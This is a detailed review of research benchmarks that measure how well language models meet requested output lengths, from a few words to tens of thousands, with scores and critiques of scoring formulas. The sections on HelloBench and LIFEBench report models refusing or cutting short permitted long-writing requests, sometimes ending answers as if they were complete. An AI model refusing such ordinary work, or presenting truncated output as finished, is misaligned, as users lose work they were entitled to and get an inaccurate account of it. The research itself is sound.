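Each limit is the length of the shortest of three ordinary answers, so the test is harder for models that usually write at length. Mistral Large had an advantage because about half the limits were no shorter than the answers it wrote without being asked to be brief. A fairer way to measure how much a model responds to the instruction is to compare its violation rate with how often its ordinary answers exceed the same limits. The Llama 3 models still did best by that comparison.

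The all-or-nothing rule matters most for models that write close to the limit, where the way a single contraction is counted can put an answer over the limit and make it lose automatically. But many of the violations were larger than a word or two. In *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a version of GPT-4 that exceeded the word limit on 62.8% of AlpacaEval-LI prompts. Their error figures imply that these answers were about 34 words too long on average. The average limit was 180 words, so accepting answers up to 10% too long would have excused some of these violations, but probably not most.

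*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) links LLM judges' preference for longer answers to the tendency of longer answers to contain more information. In AlpacaEval-LI, the baseline is exactly as long as the limit, so a compliant answer can never be longer than the baseline, and a judge that favours length will favour the baseline. The model's best strategy is therefore to write as close to the limit as it can without going over, even if the user would have been happy with half as much.

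It is unclear how strong this effect is. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers averaged 161 words after LIFT-DPO and 143 after ordinary DPO, but the LIFT-DPO model didn't win a larger share of the comparisons that reached the judge. This is some evidence against a strong effect, though the training may have changed the answers in other ways too.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the design. Every prompt states its limit in the same wording, so the results may not carry over to other phrasings, such as "Keep the response under 100 words". The prompts set no minimum lengths and no limits in characters or other units. They also suggest that longer answers may sometimes be better because writing more tokens gives a model more computation.

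### Scores from later papers

Gu and colleagues tested four models on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval-LI, GPT-3.5 kept to 91.5% of the limits, while the newer GPT-4 kept to only 37.2%. The researchers then had a program count the words in each answer and tell the model how many to delete, repeating this up to 15 times. This raised GPT-4's compliance to 99.2% and its win rate from 30.2% to 92.0%. In a separate test without the word counts, GPT-4 complied only 77.3% of the time, even with up to 15 further attempts, so it needed an outside count to meet the limits reliably.

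Violation rates seem comparable between papers, but win rates are not. Gu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B broke 7.8% of the AlpacaEval-LI limits, close to the 7.0% that Yuan and colleagues reported. But the model's win rate was 76.5% in Gu's paper and 22.5% in Yuan's. Both papers describe the same scoring rule, so the judge or the baseline answers probably differed.

Xie and Lee used MT-Bench-LI to test whether 11 models could match a stated length exactly. They removed duplicate lengths, which left 175 prompts. With a plain instruction, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 9.7% of the time and missed by an average of 6.3% of the target. The reasoning model o4-mini hit it 46.9% of the time, with an average miss of 1.7%. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, hit it 4.0% of the time, with an average miss of 23.3%.

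These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores can't be compared with the 2024 violation rates because they were tested on exact limits. The scores do help explain how a model with fairly good control of length can still exceed many maximums. If GPT-4.1 had a maximum of 180 words and aimed for exactly 180, it would typically miss by about 11 words, and any overshoot would be a violation. If it aimed for 160, it would usually comply.

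## 2024: tests with several target lengths, from a few words to 30,000

Most of the limits in AlpacaEval-LI are between 50 and 300 words. In 2024, other researchers tested lengths outside that range, from a few words to 30,000. Most of them asked for answers close to a stated length rather than under a maximum, so a model could no longer pass just by giving a very short answer.

### Nine targets in one test

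*Ruler* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds its Target Length Generation task from 2,000 questions in OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of chatbot training data. It randomly assigns each question one of nine targets: 10, 30, 50, 80, 150, 300, 500 or 700 words, or "more than 800". A sentence such as "The response should have a word count of 300 words" states the target. The lengths don't always suit the questions. One example requires 30 words to say which of three people is tallest.

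Eight of the nine targets are worded as exact lengths, but few models of the time could hit them, so the researchers score answers with two tolerance bands. A precise match must be close to the target, and a flexible match can be further away. The ninth target is a minimum, and any answer of more than 800 words counts as both kinds of match.

Li and colleagues tested 21 models in 2024 and grouped the targets into three levels. Each cell gives the percentage of precise matches, then flexible matches:

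| Model | 10 to 80 words | 150 to 500 words | 700 and over 800 | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 / 81 | 42 / 83 | 63 / 71 | 62 / 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82 / 86 | 46 / 85 | 41 / 48 | 61 / 77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35 / 40 | 30 / 66 | 18 / 21 | 29 / 44 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest overall, with 61.65% precise and 79.55% flexible matches. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did far worse, although it had kept 93% of the limits in AlpacaEval-LI, where answers well below the limit can still pass.

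### How the bands shape the scores

The precise scores make the middle targets look hardest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 75% on the short ones, 42% on the middle ones and 63% on the long ones. Most of that pattern comes from the bands:

| Target | Precise match | Precise band as a share of the target | Flexible match | Claude, precise | Claude, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–20 | ±100% | 1–20 | 82.57% | 82.57% |
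| 30 | 21–40 | ±33% | 21–40 | 74.42% | 74.42% |
| 50 | 41–60 | ±20% | 41–60 | 75.50% | 75.50% |
| 80 | 71–90 | ±13% | 61–100 | 68.18% | 92.27% |
| 150 | 131–170 | ±13% | 101–200 | 76.53% | 97.45% |
| 300 | 281–320 | ±7% | 201–400 | 24.05% | 88.61% |
| 500 | 451–550 | ±10% | 401–600 | 31.84% | 64.57% |
| 700 | 631–770 | ±10% | 601–800 | 36.52% | 53.04% |
| Over 800 | 801 or more | no upper limit | 801 or more | 91.04% | 91.04% |

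At a target of 10 words, any answer of 1 to 20 words counts as a precise match, even one twice the requested length. At 300, the band allows an error of only about 7%. A model that always writes 15% too much would get full marks for precision at 10, 30 and 50 words and none from 80 to 700, although it controls length equally well throughout.

Claude's results show the same effect. Between 150 and 300 words, its precise score drops by 52 points, while its flexible score, which allows ±33% at both targets, drops by only 9. The precise score rises at 500 and 700 words, where its band is 50% wider than at 300, and the increase is about what the wider band would explain. Precise scores therefore can't be compared across levels. Flexible scores have a milder form of the same problem, because their band narrows from ±33% at 300 words to ±14% at 700. LIFEBench, released a year later, avoids this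 problem by scoring the length deviation.

The top level also combines an exact limit, 700 words, with a minimum, more than 800 words. GPT-4 Turbo did better than Claude at 700 words, with 50% precise matches against 37%, but it passed 800 words only 31% of the time, against 91% for Claude. Claude's narrow overall lead on precise matches depends on the "more than 800" questions, the only ones that don't ask for a particular length. Without them, GPT-4 Turbo would lead by 65% to 58%.

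### One question at every target

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues paired each of 200 questions from another benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, with all nine targets. They tested six small open models and reported flexible matches.

Mistral-7B-Instruct seems to have mostly ignored the requested length. It matched no more than 2% of the targets at 80 words or below, 50.5% at 300 words and 3% at 700. Its average over the nine targets was 10.9%, and a model that wrote 300 words every time would have averaged 11.1%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct adjusted its length more and averaged 35.8%. Every model did best at 300 words except Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which did best at 500. These models evidently usually wrote a few hundred words and scored well when the target was near that length.

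Ruler is a training method that places a special token for one of the nine lengths before each answer. At test time, software inserts the token for the length the user requested. Across the six models, precise matches rose by an average of 27.97 percentage points and flexible matches by 29.57. The baselines were the developers' own chat versions, so different training data may account for some of the gain.

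### LenCtrl-Bench: targets taken from existing answers

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *PositionID*, built LenCtrl-Bench from requests and answers in three public datasets. They counted the words, sentences or paragraphs in each answer and added that number to the request, using one of 24 templates such as "Frame your response with 3 sentence(s)." Each target therefore suits its request, because a person or model has already answered the request at that length. The test set has 2,817 items and excludes code, mathematics and texts of more than 1,000 words.

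They score length by mean absolute error, the average distance from the target in either direction. When the prompt simply stated the length, GPT-4 Turbo missed by an average of 8.7 words, 2.1 sentences or 2.7 paragraphs. Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model, missed by an average of 58.2 words, 5.1 sentences or 5.9 paragraphs.

An average error of 8.7 words is hard to judge because it doesn't show which answers the error came from. Most targets given in words are short, and many are only one to four words. An error of nine words is enormous for a four-word answer but trivial for one of 500. Mean absolute error gives long targets the most weight, because the same percentage error is more words there. This is the opposite of the precise band's bias at ten words.

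Wang and colleagues also check quality with Rouge-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches the original answer in the same order. In one test, they forced GPT-4 Turbo to keep writing and cut it off at exactly the target length, which reduces the length error to zero but can end an answer mid-thought. Rouge-L fell only from 22.5 to 21.6, still above the 21.0 for complete answers from prompts with worked examples. A model could therefore score well on both length and Rouge-L with unfinished answers.

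PositionID prompting, the method that gave the paper its name, has the model write a running number after each word, sentence or paragraph. With it, GPT-4 Turbo's error fell to 4.8 words and 0.5 sentences. Numbering helped only with the unit being numbered. When the model numbered words, its sentence error was 3.5, worse than with no numbering. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, did worse with the method than without it.

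### LongBench-Write: thousands of words

None of these tests sets an exact target above 1,000 words. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) asks for much longer texts. It reports that over 1% of prompts in WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4, explicitly request more than 2,000 words.

Their benchmark, LongBench-Write, has 120 writing requests, half in English and half in Chinese, where they count characters instead of words. The researchers took the requests from user logs and rewrote them to remove personal details. Every request states a length, ranging from under 500 words to nearly 20,000, with a median of 1,550. GPT-4o judges the quality of each answer, with instructions to ignore its length, and a formula scores the length from 0 to 100. Bai and colleagues call this score S_l:

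- If the answer is too long, S_l = 100 × [1 − (output length ÷ target length − 1) ÷ 3].
- If the answer is too short, S_l = 100 × [1 − (target length ÷ output length − 1) ÷ 2].

Negative results count as zero. For a target of 1,000 words, the formula gives these scores:

| Output length | Length deviation | S_l |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words | −70% | 0 |
| 500 words | −50% | 50 |
| 800 words | −20% | 87.5 |
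| 1,000 words | 0% | 100 |
| 1,250 words | +25% | 91.7 |
| 2,000 words | +100% | 66.7 |
| 4,000 words | +300% | 0 |

The score falls faster for answers that are too short than for answers that are too long, because Bai and colleagues consider short answers the worse problem. Small misses lose few points, so a model with an average in the high 80s may still be missing the target by a fifth. Any answer below a third of the target gets zero, so the score can't distinguish between the worst answers.

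The next table shows the average length of each model's answers, with S_l in brackets. LongWriter-9B-DPO is a model that the researchers trained to write at length:

| Requested length | Average request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | LongWriter-9B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 294 | 357 (87.0) | 358 (91.0) | 291 (92.0) | 317 (82.5) |
| 500 to 2,000 | 894 | 927 (93.6) | 885 (91.4) | 660 (81.2) | 1,005 (81.7) |
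| 2,000 to 4,000 | 2,477 | 1,891 (81.3) | 1,515 (65.5) | 778 (12.3) | 2,972 (76.8) |
| 4,000 or more | 8,000 | 2,399 (26.0) | 1,549 (5.6) | 907 (0) | 8,598 (90.3) |

GPT-4o's answers were about the right length up to 2,000 words and then almost stopped growing. When the average requested length more than tripled, from 2,477 to 8,000 words, its answers grew by 34 words. GPT-4 Turbo levelled off at roughly 800 to 900 words, which fits its trouble with the "more than 800" target in the Target Length Generation task.

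LongWriter-9B-DPO's average for the shortest requests is closer to the target than Claude's, but its S_l is lower, so its individual answers must have missed the target by more.

Bai and colleagues also made a smaller test, LongWrite-Ruler (unrelated to the Ruler method), to measure how output length changes with requested length. It has four requests in English and the same four in Chinese, including an article on the history of the Roman Empire. Each request is repeated with targets of 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 words. None of the eight models tested averaged much more than 2,000 words at any target. For requests above 10,000 words, average output fell as the requested length grew, because more of the replies were refusals.

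### Why the answers stopped near 2,000 words

Caps on output tokens do not seem to fully explain why the models wrote too little. Bai and colleagues checked the outputs behind their curve and found none that the cap had cut off. GPT-4o mini had a cap of 16,384 tokens and still averaged only 1,631 words on LongBench-Write's longest requests. The caps did prevent GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from reaching 8,000 words, since they could write at most 4,096 tokens per reply in these tests, or roughly 3,000 English words.

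The researchers suspected fine-tuning instead, the stage in which developers train a model on example requests and answers. Few of these answers run past 2,000 words. To test the idea, they took GLM-4-9B, an open model that had not yet gone through this stage, and a set of 180,000 examples. They made three versions of the set by removing every answer above a certain length, trained a model on each version, and measured how much it could write:

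| Longest answer allowed in training | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two rows are the most convincing because the longest output doubled even though the two training sets differ by only about 3,400 examples out of 180,000.

Bai and colleagues then tried to increase the length models could write. They collected 6,000 requests for long texts and had GPT-4o answer them with AgentWrite, which first plans every paragraph, with a word count for each, and then writes the paragraphs one at a time. The answers run from 2,000 to 32,000 words. After training on these as well as the original examples, GLM-4-9B could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Its S_l for requests of 4,000 words or more was 80.3, compared with zero without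 the added examples.

The longest answers in the training data seem to limit how much a model will write, but not every long text teaches a model to write at length. In another run, the researchers took 6,000 long texts, many of them web pages, and had a model invent a request for each. A model trained on these pairs still scored zero on the longest requests. Bai and colleagues blame this on the messiness of the texts and on requests that were unlike those of real users.

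Preventing the model from stopping didn't work either. The researchers set the probability of the end token to zero until GLM-4-9B-chat had reached the requested length. The model filled the extra space by repeating its answer, single words, or sometimes emoji.

The ceiling also depends on how the request is set out. *LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) asked for texts of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens with many listed parts, such as a diary entry for every week of a year or a plan for each floor of a 100-storey building. At the shorter length, GPT-4o mini wrote about 8,900 words on average, more than five times what it wrote for LongBench-Write's longest requests. It completed 97% of the parts but followed only 33% of the instructions about what particular parts should contain. A list of parts may get a model past the ceiling in the same way as AgentWrite's paragraph plan.

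### HelloBench: minimums up to 16,000 words

Que, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *HelloBench*, tested long writing with minimums. Most of their 647 prompts name no number and only ask for an answer that is long enough. For a separate experiment, they took the prompts for stories, essays, screenplays and similar pieces and required the text to be "no shorter than" 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 words. These are the average lengths, in words:

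| Minimum | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yi-Large | LongWriter-GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,121 | 941 | 766 | 3,035 |
| 2,000 | 1,636 | 2,380 | 994 | 3,351 |
| 4,000 | 1,949 | 3,846 | 904 | 5,279 |
| 8,000 | 1,613 | 5,471 | 791 | 8,037 |
| 16,000 | 1,368 | 5,549 | 788 | 10,010 |

This version of GPT-4o could write up to 16,384 tokens, four times as many as the one Bai and colleagues tested, but its average answer never reached 2,000 words. It wrote less when asked for 16,000 words than when asked for 2,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers grew with the target length until they levelled off at about 5,500 words. Its output limit in this test was 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which may have held it back.

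GPT-4o's mean absolute error was 473.6 words with a minimum of 2,000 words and 14,631.6 with a minimum of 16,000. The second figure equals the gap between 16,000 and the average length of its answers, so every answer must have been too short. With the 2,000-word minimum, that gap is only 364 words. The error is larger than the gap because some answers ran over 2,000 words, and the measure counts the excess as error even though a minimum allows it. This adds about 55 words to the error, so the 473.6 figure slightly overstates how badly GPT-4o did.

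Some models refused outright. Yi-Large's refusal rate rose from 35.8% with a minimum of 2,000 words to 68.3% with a minimum of 16,000. Que and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with "Given the constraints of this platform". Their printed example of a Yi-Large refusal opens with an apology instead, so the true rates may be higher. GPT-4o sometimes responded that 16,000 words was too much for a single reply and offered an outline and a shorter version.

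In an answer of this kind, the model tells the user that the text will be short. Other replies ended as if complete, such as a GPT-4o article that stopped at 2,204 words when the minimum was 4,000. A length score doesn't distinguish between the two, but a user might prefer to be told that the text is shorter than requested.

Quality fell as the minimum length rose. Que and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a checklist about each text and converted the answers to a scale from −300 to 100, where a score above zero is acceptable. Scores for GPT-4o's own texts fell from 48 with no minimum to −137 with a minimum of 16,000 words, and Claude's fell from 41 to −25. These scores are rough, since their correlation with human ratings was only 0.32.

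HelloBench also casts doubt on Bai and colleagues' conclusion that their long training examples don't make a model write more in general. With no minimum length, LongWriter-GLM4-9B averaged 3,035 words on these prompts, while GLM-4-9B, the ordinary chat version of the same model, averaged 930. The prompts ask for a thorough treatment, which may encourage long answers, but a request for at least 2,000 words added only about 300 more.

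### Scores since 2024

All the results so far are for models from 2024 or earlier. Output caps were already rising quickly that year. Que and colleagues note that OpenAI's cap rose from 4,096 tokens for the first GPT-4o to 65,536 for o1-mini within months.

Among these papers, *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports the highest score on the full LongBench-Write. Its 32-billion-parameter model has a length score (S_l) of 84.2 and a quality score of 88.4, compared with 82.6 and 85.4 for LongWriter-9B-DPO. The improvement in length score is small, and a single answer scoring 84.2 would still be 47% too long or 24% too short. The paper labels S_l a measure of "long-horizon structure", but the scores it lists for older models are Bai and colleagues' length scores.

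*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reused LongBench-Write and LenCtrl-Bench to test a training method for small open models. Its best S_l was 96.75, for a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that scored 78.89 before the training. All its targets were under 4,000 words, so the result doesn't cover the range in which GPT-4o had scored 5.6. Neither paper tested the leading commercial models of its year, and the 2024 ceiling of about 2,000 words may not apply to current ones.

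## 2025: LIFEBench and its ten target lengths

The tests from 2024 used different requests and scores, so their results for short and long targets are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues built LIFEBench to cover the whole range of lengths in one benchmark. It combines each of 360 tasks with ten target lengths and all three kinds of limit.

### Building the 10,800 requests

The ten targets double from 16 to 8,192 words, or the same numbers of characters in Chinese. Each task is combined with every target and each of three kinds of limit, which makes 30 requests per task and 10,800 in all. A model that always writes about the same amount therefore can't score well throughout, whereas it could on IFEval, which mixes minimums and maximums.

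Half of the tasks in each category are in English and half in Chinese:

| Category | Tasks | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 120 | Open-ended questions from sites such as Quora, Stack Exchange and Zhihu |
| Creative writing | 120 | Film scripts, short stories, news summaries and blog titles to expand or continue |
| Reasoning | 80 | Problems written by GPT-4o, such as explaining abnormal swings in a currency |
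| Summarising | 40 | Documents of 10,000 to 15,000 words |

LIFEBench uses tasks that people could reasonably answer at many lengths. It leaves out labelling, where the answer is always short, and translation, where the length depends on the original. It also excludes questions with only one narrow answer, such as the sum of 3 and 5, because a 2,000-word answer would not be sensible. Two smaller add-on sets cover some of the excluded tasks. In one, models must label a text in exactly 2, 4 or 8 words, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored at least 98 out of 100 at each length.

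Some combinations of task and target still make little sense. In one case, the model must "expand" a short story to exactly 16 words, which is shorter than the story. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to write an 8,192-character summary of a Chinese speech, saying that a summary should be far shorter. LIFEBench counts that reply as a failure, though a human editor might say the same.

The 26 models tested date from spring 2025 or earlier. Three appear twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

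### Length Score

LIFEBench converts the length deviation (LD) into a Length Score from 0 to 100. In the formulas, LD is a fraction, so an answer that is 20% too short has an LD of −0.2:

- **Exact limit:** 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short, and 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if it is too long.
- **At-most limit:** 100 if the answer keeps to the limit, and 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if it is too long.
- **At-least limit:** 100 if the answer keeps to the limit, and 100 × e^(5 × LD) if it is too short.

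The two constants are k1 = 5 and k2 = 2. If a user asks for exactly 1,000 words, an answer of 1,200 words has an LD of 0.2 and scores 100 × e^(−0.4), or about 67. An answer of 800 words has an LD of −0.2 and scores 100 × e^(−1), or about 37.

The last column of this table gives S_l, the length score from LongBench-Write, for comparison:

| Length deviation | Exact | At most | At least | S_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
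| −50% | 8 | 100 | 8 | 50 |
| −20% | 37 | 100 | 37 | 88 |
| −10% | 61 | 100 | 61 | 94 |
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| +10% | 82 | 82 | 100 | 97 |
| +20% | 67 | 67 | 100 | 93 |
| +50% | 37 | 37 | 100 | 83 |
| +100% | 14 | 14 | 100 | 67 |

Length Score is much stricter than S_l, so the same answers can score in the 80s on S_l and in the 30s on Length Score. It also penalizes answers that are too short more than those that are too long, because a user can delete extra text but would have to write whatever is missing. An answer that is 20% too short gets the same score as one that is 50% too long. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the constants as "set empirically" and don't derive them.

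This asymmetry lowers scores on long targets, where most models write too little. A model that wrote 30% too much for every short target and 30% too little for every long one would score 55 on the short targets and 22 on the long ones. Part of any drop in Length Score between short and long targets therefore comes from the formula.

The paper's appendix gives sample scores of 22.3 for an answer 50% too long and 0.2 for one 200% too long. Both versions of the paper state k2 = 2, which would make these scores 36.8 and 1.8. The printed scores fit k2 = 3, so they may be left over from an earlier setting. The sample scores for answers that are too short are correct. If the scoring program used 3, an answer 20% too long would score 55 instead of 67. The published averages don't show which value the program used, so that would have to be checked in the released code.

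### Overall results

Under exact limits, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. The exceptions were o3-mini (75.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (61.3), and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). A score below 60 may reflect fairly small errors, since a model whose answers were all 11% too short would score 58.

The table shows seven of the models. The average miss is the length deviation under exact limits, without its sign:

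| Model | Average miss | Exact | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 51.9 | 90.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |
| LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B | 102% | 31.9 | 84.1 | 79.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 26.7 | 85.9 | 63.0 |

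At-most and at-least limits were much easier. Nineteen models averaged above 90 on at-most limits and six on at-least limits. But as in IFEval, many of these limits are very loose. A model that normally writes 600 words, for example, would meet a maximum of 8,192 without adjusting its length. A refusal also gets full marks under an at-most limit, because it is short.

Some models could not reach the longest target in English. Zhang and colleagues chose 8,192 words to match the smallest output cap among the models, but that cap is 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. In the paper's list, nine of the 26 entries have this cap: Gemini 2.0 Flash, both DeepSeek models and all six Qwen entries. A model that used all 8,192 tokens would still score only about 26 on an exact target of 8,192 English words.

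Training for long texts didn't improve length control in general. LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B scored lower under exact limits than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and LongWriter-GLM4-9B scored 37.4, compared with 35.2 for the ordinary chat version. Both LongWriter models gained mainly on the longest targets.

Models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings tended to have higher Length Scores, but the two measures were not closely related. Across 15 models, Zhang and colleagues found correlations between 0.64 and 0.78, depending on the category of prompt. DeepSeek-R1 had a much higher overall rating than o3-mini (1358 against 1305) but a far lower Length Score (47.7 against 75.4).

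LIFEBench also checked whether models sacrificed quality to reach the required length. GPT-4o rated answers to 200 of the English requests on five qualities, such as relevance and clarity, and was told to ignore length. For most models, ratings peaked at targets of around 512 or 1,024 words and then fell by less than one point out of ten. The paper concludes that models generally don't pad their answers with nonsense to reach a target, although several open models sometimes ran past 8,192 words by repeating themselves. For half of the 20 models tested, longer answers had clearly higher ratings. The longer answers may have been better, or GPT-4o may favour length even when told to ignore it.

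### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Zhang and colleagues credit reasoning models with the best control of length. The five highest scores under exact limits do belong to reasoning models, but several of these are also among the strongest models in the test. Comparing each reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart is fairer. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first:

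| Models | Exact score | Average miss | At-most score | At-least score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 → 61.3 | 30% → 33% | 96.8 → 96.5 | 90.1 → 93.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 → 57.7 | 22% → 23% | 95.6 → 89.9 | 90.3 → 89.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 → 50.6 | 23% → 29% | 99.9 → 97.8 | 89.3 → 85.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 → 57.8 | 19% → 23% | 97.2 → 93.0 | 87.4 → 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 → 44.0 | 36% → 53% | 95.2 → 90.2 | 84.7 → 91.2 |
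| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.3 → 47.7 | 27% → 36% | 96.7 → 93.8 | 79.7 → 74.1 |

The exact score rose in four pairs and fell in two, and the average change was less than half a point. In all six pairs, the reasoning model had a larger average miss and a lower at-most score.

The Claude and Qwen3 pairs are the most informative, because each compares one model with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were trained differently, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash was an experimental model with a much higher output cap. In the three Claude and Qwen3 pairs, reasoning raised the score under exact limits by 5.9, 5.6 and 0.2 points, so it seems to help somewhat.

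A model's score can rise while its average miss grows, because a few very long answers can raise the average miss a lot but barely affect the average score. An answer three times the target length scores below 2, so an even longer one scores only slightly lower. Claude's larger average miss comes from the 16-word target. Without that target, its average miss falls from 24% to 22% when reasoning is turned on.

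Xie and Lee found a similar pattern when they asked for texts of exact lengths from 1 to 1,000 words. Turning on reasoning raised the share of exact hits from 0.6% to 5.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, but its average miss grew from 49% to 68%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, exact hits rose from 0.6% to 1.8%, while the average miss grew from 108% to 1,606%. Both models also produced more very long answers with reasoning on.

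Zhang and colleagues looked at how reasoning helps by reading Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working on a story about a day at the beach:

| Target | Words of working | Words in the answer | Length deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 466 | 16 | 0% |
| 1,024 | 5,910 | 1,088 | +6% |
| 8,192 | 9,624 | 8,961 | +9% |

For the 16-word version, Claude wrote several one-sentence drafts, numbered the words in each, and chose one with exactly 16. For 1,024 words, it drafted the whole story, counted the words sentence by sentence, and concluded that it had met the target exactly, but the answer was 64 words too long. For 8,192 words, it gave each section a word budget and then wrote the story section by section. These are single examples, and the longest went much better than Claude's average at that target. They still show that controlling length through reasoning can take many extra words, since the reasoning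 for the 16-word answer was 29 times as long as the answer.

Other research suggests that reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on IFEval with and without a request to reason step by step, and 13 did worse when they reasoned. Llama-3-8B-Instruct followed 75.2% of instructions without reasoning and 59.0% with it. The losses were much smaller for models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2% with its reasoning mode on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

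Li and colleagues read the answers that reasoning had changed and found that it helped with formatting and with precise demands, such as using exactly 15 capitalised words, but hurt when the model concentrated on planning the content and overlooked a simpler instruction. Exceeding a word limit was one of the common errors. They also found that, when models wrote their answers after reasoning, their internal calculations usually drew less strongly on the words of each instruction.

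The two sets of results are compatible. Only a small part of IFEval tests length, so its total scores are a poor measure of whether a model can hit an exact number. The overlooked word limits that Li and colleagues describe are also consistent with the lower at-most scores in all six LIFEBench pairs. Reasoning can help when the model uses it to count, as Claude did, but a model that reasons won't necessarily count.

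### Task, language and input length

Summarising had the lowest Length Score of the four categories for 19 of the 26 models, and creative writing had the highest for 14. Models did worse on summaries mainly at short targets, where they had to reduce at least 10,000 words to a sentence or two. At long targets, they did slightly better on summaries than on other tasks, perhaps because the document gave them more to write about.

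To separate the effect of a long input from that of summarising, Zhang and colleagues cut 16 of the documents to three lengths: under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000, and over 5,000. They asked each model to write a continuation of each text at each of the ten target lengths. Length Score fell as the input grew for 21 of the 26 models, by as much as 13.6 points. According to the appendix, however, longer inputs helped models write longer continuations. Both can be true if the losses at short targets outweighed the gains at long ones, but each model had only 16 texts per input length, so small differences at a single target may be due to chance.

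According to the paper's main text, nearly all models did worse in Chinese than in English, but according to its appendix, neither language was consistently harder. The clearer finding is that models tended to write more, relative to the target, in Chinese than in English. At a target of 128, GPT-4o's English answers were 2% too short on average and its Chinese answers were 34% too long. o3-mini was an exception, with English answers almost exactly on target and Chinese answers 9% too short.

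Zhang and colleagues suggest a language bias, possibly from the training data. The unit of length may also explain part of the difference. A Chinese text usually has more characters than its English translation has words, so a limit of 128 characters leaves room for less content than a limit of 128 words. A model that puts the same amount of content into both answers would overshoot in Chinese. Long targets would also be easier to reach in Chinese, and most models did fall short by less at 8,192 characters than at 8,192 words.

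The researchers also asked for answers in Markdown, HTML or LaTeX and removed the markup before counting. At a target of 128 words, asking for Markdown lowered the scores of all six models reported, by between 2 and 16 points. The effect was mixed at other lengths, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 27 points at 512 words.

### Testing the claimed maximum output

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could write as much as their providers' published output caps allow, by asking for at least 32,768 words. They lowered this minimum to match the cap for models capped below 32,768 tokens. They used the 320 tasks other than summaries and removed answers with repeated content by hand.

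Most models fell well short even in their longest answers. Only seven entries, all Claude or Qwen models, met the minimum in the longest 10% of their answers. In the longest 25%, only Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B did. The researchers conclude that models don't reach their advertised output lengths.

This comparison favours models with low caps. All the Qwen entries had a cap of 8,192 tokens, so their minimum was far below the 32,768 words required of o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the published version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues derived the token counts from word statistics, so they are estimates. A model also won't necessarily write up to its cap when asked. Still, most models in the test stopped long before reaching their caps.

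LIFEBench also tested 16 of the models with targets of 16,384 words and, where the cap allowed, 32,768. No model scored above 30 on the exact limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 16,384 words, where it wrote about 11,000 words, an average deviation of −33%. With the 32,768-word target it wrote less, about 9,500 words, a deviation of −71%. GPT-4o's output also shrank in HelloBench when the requested length increased.

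### Refusals and early stops

Some models fell short because they declined to write the text. Zhang and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "exceeds the capacity" and "a single response". They counted a matching answer as a direct refusal if it was under 100 words, and as a refusal with an attempt if it was longer. One direct refusal, from o3-mini, was "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." In the longer answers, the model typically explains that the full text is too long and offers an outline, a shorter version or the first part.

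Such answers were very rare at targets up to 1,024 words and began to appear at 2,048. At 4,096 words, they made up less than 5% of responses for most models. At 8,192 words, the average across models passed 10%, and the rate for o1-mini and o3-mini was close to 50%. o3-mini mostly refused, while o1-mini usually wrote something shorter. The Llama models refused least.

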